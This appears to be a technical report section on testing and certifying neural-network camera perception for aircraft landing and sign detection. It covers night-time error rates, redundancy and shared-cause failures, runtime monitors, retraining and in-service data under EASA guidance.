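The team first replaces the loss with a measure related to the hazard. It runs 2,000 simulated landings in each lighting condition and counts those where one unit's position estimate is more than 3 metres wrong for at least two seconds. It finds none in 6,000 daytime landings and 20 in 2,000 night landings, a rate of 1%. If a tenth of landings in service are at night, one unit fails on one landing in 1,000. The team also confirms in closed-loop runs that errors of this kind can steer the aircraft off the runway.

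| Part of the entry | Before the tests | After the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Failure condition | Incorrect lateral steering during landing | Unchanged |
| Severity and objective | Catastrophic, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | Unchanged |
| Network-level causes | Noise or distortion missing from the training data | Also wrong estimates at night, although the training data include night |
| Rate for one unit | No figure | 10⁻² per night landing, 10⁻³ per landing overall |
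| Protection | Comparison of three units | Daylight use only, until tests show how often the units fail together |
| Further tests | None listed | Night landings with all three cameras, and landings near sunset |

The night errors are a new cause of a known failure condition, but they fit neither of the study's network-level examples. The training data includes darkness, so it is neither a distortion missing from that data nor an unfamiliar input. The errors do fall under the study's broader definition, in which any network behaviour that can lead to a higher-level failure condition is itself a failure condition, even if some wrong answers are normal for a trained model.

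The revised entry also needs a requirement that the new tests can check. Under the study's example requirements, the units must calculate the aircraft's heading relative to the runway, but not its sideways position. A network could therefore meet them while the aircraft was on the grass beside the runway, travelling parallel to the centreline.

### The ten-cycle rule

A single perception unit can't detect that its own estimate is wrong, so the engineers use three units and have the flight management system compare their estimates. The system must announce a failure when the estimates from all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This rule doesn't specify a tolerance, so the examples below assume that estimates within half a metre of each other agree. In these examples, the aircraft is on the centreline, so the correct estimate is zero.

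| Estimates, metres | Announcement | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0, 0.1, 3.0 | None | One unit is wrong |
| 0.0, 3.0, 3.1 | None | Two units agree on a wrong answer |
| 0.0, 1.5, 3.0 | After ten cycles | No two units agree |
| 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | None | All three agree on a wrong answer |

The delay before the announcement also matters, but the study doesn't specify how long a cycle is. The training images are one second apart. If the cycles are too, an aircraft rolling at 60 knots and pointing 2 degrees off the runway heading would travel 309 metres and drift 11 metres sideways before the announcement. With ten cycles a second, it would drift about 1 metre. Testers should also deliberately try a sequence in which two estimates agree on every tenth cycle, because each agreement restarts the count and prevents the announcement.

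If the system stops steering when it announces a failure, the hazard changes from incorrect steering to loss of steering, which the study also classes as catastrophic. The rule reduces the danger only if a pilot or another system can take over in time.

### How a shared cause defeats three units

Three units look attractive because AND logic multiplies their failure probabilities. If each unit is wrong on one landing in 1,000 and they fail independently, all three are wrong on one landing in a billion. That appears to meet the objective for catastrophic failure conditions on a one-hour flight.

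In the worked example, however, every observed error occurred at night. Each unit has a 1% chance of being wrong on a night landing, so the chance that all three are wrong is 10⁻⁶ if their errors are otherwise independent. A tenth of landings are at night, which gives 10⁻⁷ per landing, a hundred times the first result. These probabilities are much higher if some errors have a cause that affects all three units at once.

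| Assumption | All three wrong, per landing |
|---|---|
| Errors independent, average rate used for every landing | 10⁻⁹ |
| Errors only at night, otherwise independent | 10⁻⁷ |
| One error in 20 affects all three units | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Every error affects all three units | 10⁻³ |

Getting back to 10⁻⁹ would require that no more than about one error in a million have a shared cause. Even that limit assumes that the system is wrong only when all three units are. The study doesn't specify how the flight management system chooses among the estimates. If it uses any two that agree, two matching errors are enough to make it wrong. In the example, at least two units are wrong on up to 3 × 10⁻⁵ of landings, even with independent errors at night.

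Shared training data are an obvious source of shared errors. The study adopts only the network trained on all four lighting conditions, and it doesn't require different networks in the three units. If none of the units has learned to recognize a wet runway at night, all three may follow the same bright reflection. The different camera positions might help, but the study can't show this because all its images come from the right wing.

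Research on other vision systems gives little reason to expect redundant networks to make independent errors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) presents evidence that when networks process the same sensor's data, their errors are generally too correlated for redundancy to be effective. It warns against assuming independence even between different sensors. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) reports substantial correlations between the errors of models that shared algorithms, training data or a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt for particular tasks).

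EASA wants applicants to check that items meant to be independent have uncorrelated errors. But the correlation coefficient can be tiny even when the problem is serious. In the night example, the coefficient for two units is only 0.009, yet they fail together ten times as often as they would if they failed independently at their average rates.

A clearer test is to run all the units on the same landings and count how often they fail together. In 10,000 night landings, independent units with a 1% error rate would all fail together 0.01 times on average. If one error in 20 had a shared cause, they would all fail together about five times. The test would very probably reveal a shared cause that large, but ruling out a share of one in a million would take about 300 million night landings without a joint failure. Testing can therefore show that the units are too dependent, but it can't realistically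 show that they are independent enough for a catastrophic failure condition.

### Choosing a mitigation

Each way of dealing with the night errors creates new work for testers.

| Mitigation | Effect on the night errors | Tests it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower ODD | Avoids them by switching the system off at night | Switch-off at the limit, and performance just inside it |
| Input filter | Little, because night images are familiar | Unfamiliar images to reject and ordinary ones to accept |
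| Output monitor | Catches estimates that conflict with another source | Real network errors to catch, and correct estimates to leave alone |
| Different second channel | Provides another estimate when the cameras are wrong | Both channels on the same landings, with a count of joint failures |
| Crew procedure | Pilot takes over the steering | Pilots in a simulator, with failures they don't expect |
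| Retraining | May reduce them | All performance tests again, in every condition |

Narrowing the ODD is usually the quickest option. Dalla Corte's example system, which guides helicopter pilots towards a runway, works only when the sun is more than 5 degrees above the horizon. An aircraft can calculate the sun's elevation from its clock and position, so the limit is easy to enforce. Testers should then concentrate on landings just inside the limit, when glare and long shadows are likely. The drawback is that the system is unavailable outside the limit, so it cannot help an incapacitated pilot align with the runway at night.

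A second channel helps most if it works on a different principle. In Forsberg and colleagues' design, one network finds lights mainly with a low-light camera, and another finds surfaces and markings mainly with an infrared camera. Either set can be enough for the pilot to continue. The system also compares each detection with a database of known lights and markings, so a false detection reaches the pilot only if the database is wrong too. They haven't tested the design, and its parts aren't fully independent. The system uses the aircraft's position to work out where each light is, so a navigation error could make it reject every real light. Testers should inject that error, as well as fog thick enough to blind both cameras.

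Crew procedures need the same scrutiny. In the 3 seconds Pai allows for a pilot to react, an aircraft at 60 knots covers 93 metres. A pilot who knows a failure is coming will probably react faster than one who has watched the system work for two years. Crew procedures also can't help in the version of the runway-alignment system that has no human to override it.

### Testing a monitor

A monitor can fail by missing a wrong output or by rejecting a good one. Suppose a system is wrong on one landing in 1,000, and its monitor catches 95% of these errors and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other landings. Undetected errors fall to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per landing, but the monitor raises roughly ten false alarms for every real error it catches.

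Whether this is an improvement depends on what happens after an alarm. In the sign detector, a false alarm might switch off a helpful warning until the next sign, a minor loss. In the runway-alignment system, it might switch off the steering just after touchdown. Without a pilot or second channel to take over, the monitor would have increased the rate of dangerous events from one landing in 1,000 to one in 100.

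The monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate need different test sets. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 5% of wrong outputs, a team needs to test it on 59 independent wrong outputs, and it must catch all of them. To show with the same confidence that false alarms occur on fewer than one landing in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 ordinary landings without an alarm. An alarm that comes too late to prevent harm should count as a miss.

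The wrong outputs should be ones the network actually produced. A filter might reject 95% of artificially distorted images but only 40% of the images that cause network errors. Its useful detection rate would then be 40%, and the example would have 6 × 10⁻⁴ undetected errors per landing, twelve times the expected figure.

EASA notes that checking whether a component is within its limits can be fairly simple when there are only a few numerical inputs. For images, it suggests a discriminator, which Dalla Corte describes as a second trained model that scores how familiar an input is. A discriminator does not rely on an expert's list of conditions, but it also needs its own tests. The GE engineers leave unresolved how to define an abnormal image precisely enough to design the filter.

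The filters in the three perception units can also share a weakness. If unfamiliar fog makes all three reject their images, the aircraft loses every source of guidance at once. Testers therefore need to run the filters together and count the landings on which all three stop giving estimates.

### What still counts after retraining

Narrowing the ODD or adding a monitor or a second channel doesn't change the network, so the team can keep the network's earlier test results for the conditions that remain. The team has to recalculate the overall failure rate for the new mix of conditions and repeat the tests of the whole system.

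Retraining changes the network and can make it worse overall, as happened when TaxiNet was retrained with extra intersection images. The team can keep its hazard list, ODD, scenarios and correct labels, because none of these depends on the weights, but the old pass rates and proofs apply only to the old network.

The team can run the new network on recorded images with little effort, but it has to repeat closed-loop tests from the start. Timing measurements on the aircraft's computer may still hold if the network has the same size and structure. The team should check again that conversion to lower-precision arithmetic doesn't change the outputs.

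Tests of the surrounding parts also need repeating. If the developers have added snowy images to the training data, an old input filter may still reject snowy images that the new network can handle. If they have retrained all three perception units on the same new images, the units may share errors that they didn't share before.

Repeated attempts also make a pass weaker evidence that a component meets its target. A sign detector whose failure rate is just above the target has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires about 15,000 encounters without a failure. If the developers retrain it ten times without improving it and run a fresh test each time, there is a 40% chance that at least one version passes. Reusing the same test images would weaken the evidence further. The team should therefore report every attempt and set a stricter pass rule if it expects to make several.

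### When data from service reopen the analysis

EASA wants applicants to decide before entry into service which data to record, which measures to track, and what values should trigger a response. It suggests updating the original safety analysis with these data to check that the aircraft still meets its safety objectives.

For the sign detector, the team assumed that one sign in 2,000 would combine dusk, a wet surface and snow, so it would expect five such signs in 10,000 encounters. It could investigate if it sees more than ten, which would happen only about 1.4% of the time if its assumption were correct. If the true frequency were one in 500, the team would expect 20 and would almost certainly notice. Snow alone would then cause 10⁻³ misses per sign, five times the component's target, even though the detector hadn't changed.

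Missed signs are harder to count because the detector leaves no record of them. Engineers can compare the aircraft's recorded path with a surveyed map of signs to find places where an alert should have sounded. For the runway-alignment system, they could compare the network's estimates with the aircraft's position from satellite navigation in landings where the pilot took over. They would also need to check a sample of uneventful landings to find errors that nobody noticed.

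*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) recommends monitoring for drift, a gradual change in the inputs or in how they relate to the correct outputs. It concludes that practical guidance for this stage is still vague or depends on processes run by developers and operators. However, EASA has an established procedure for unsafe conditions in aircraft in service. Manufacturers collect and report the evidence, and EASA can respond with an airworthiness directive, a binding instruction to operators. For the sign detector, the directive might be to stop relying on the alert in snow.

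In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA states that its proposed rules prevent continuous learning in safety-related AI systems, so the network would not correct itself. Developers would have to train a new version and repeat the tests before replacing the old one.

Maintenance can also require the team to revise the hazard analysis. The GE engineers list sensor updates and calibration changes among the causes of out-of-distribution input. If an airline replaces a camera with a newer model, the images may have different colours or sharpness even though the weather and airports are the same. The team should test the network and its filter with the new camera before aircraft fly with it.
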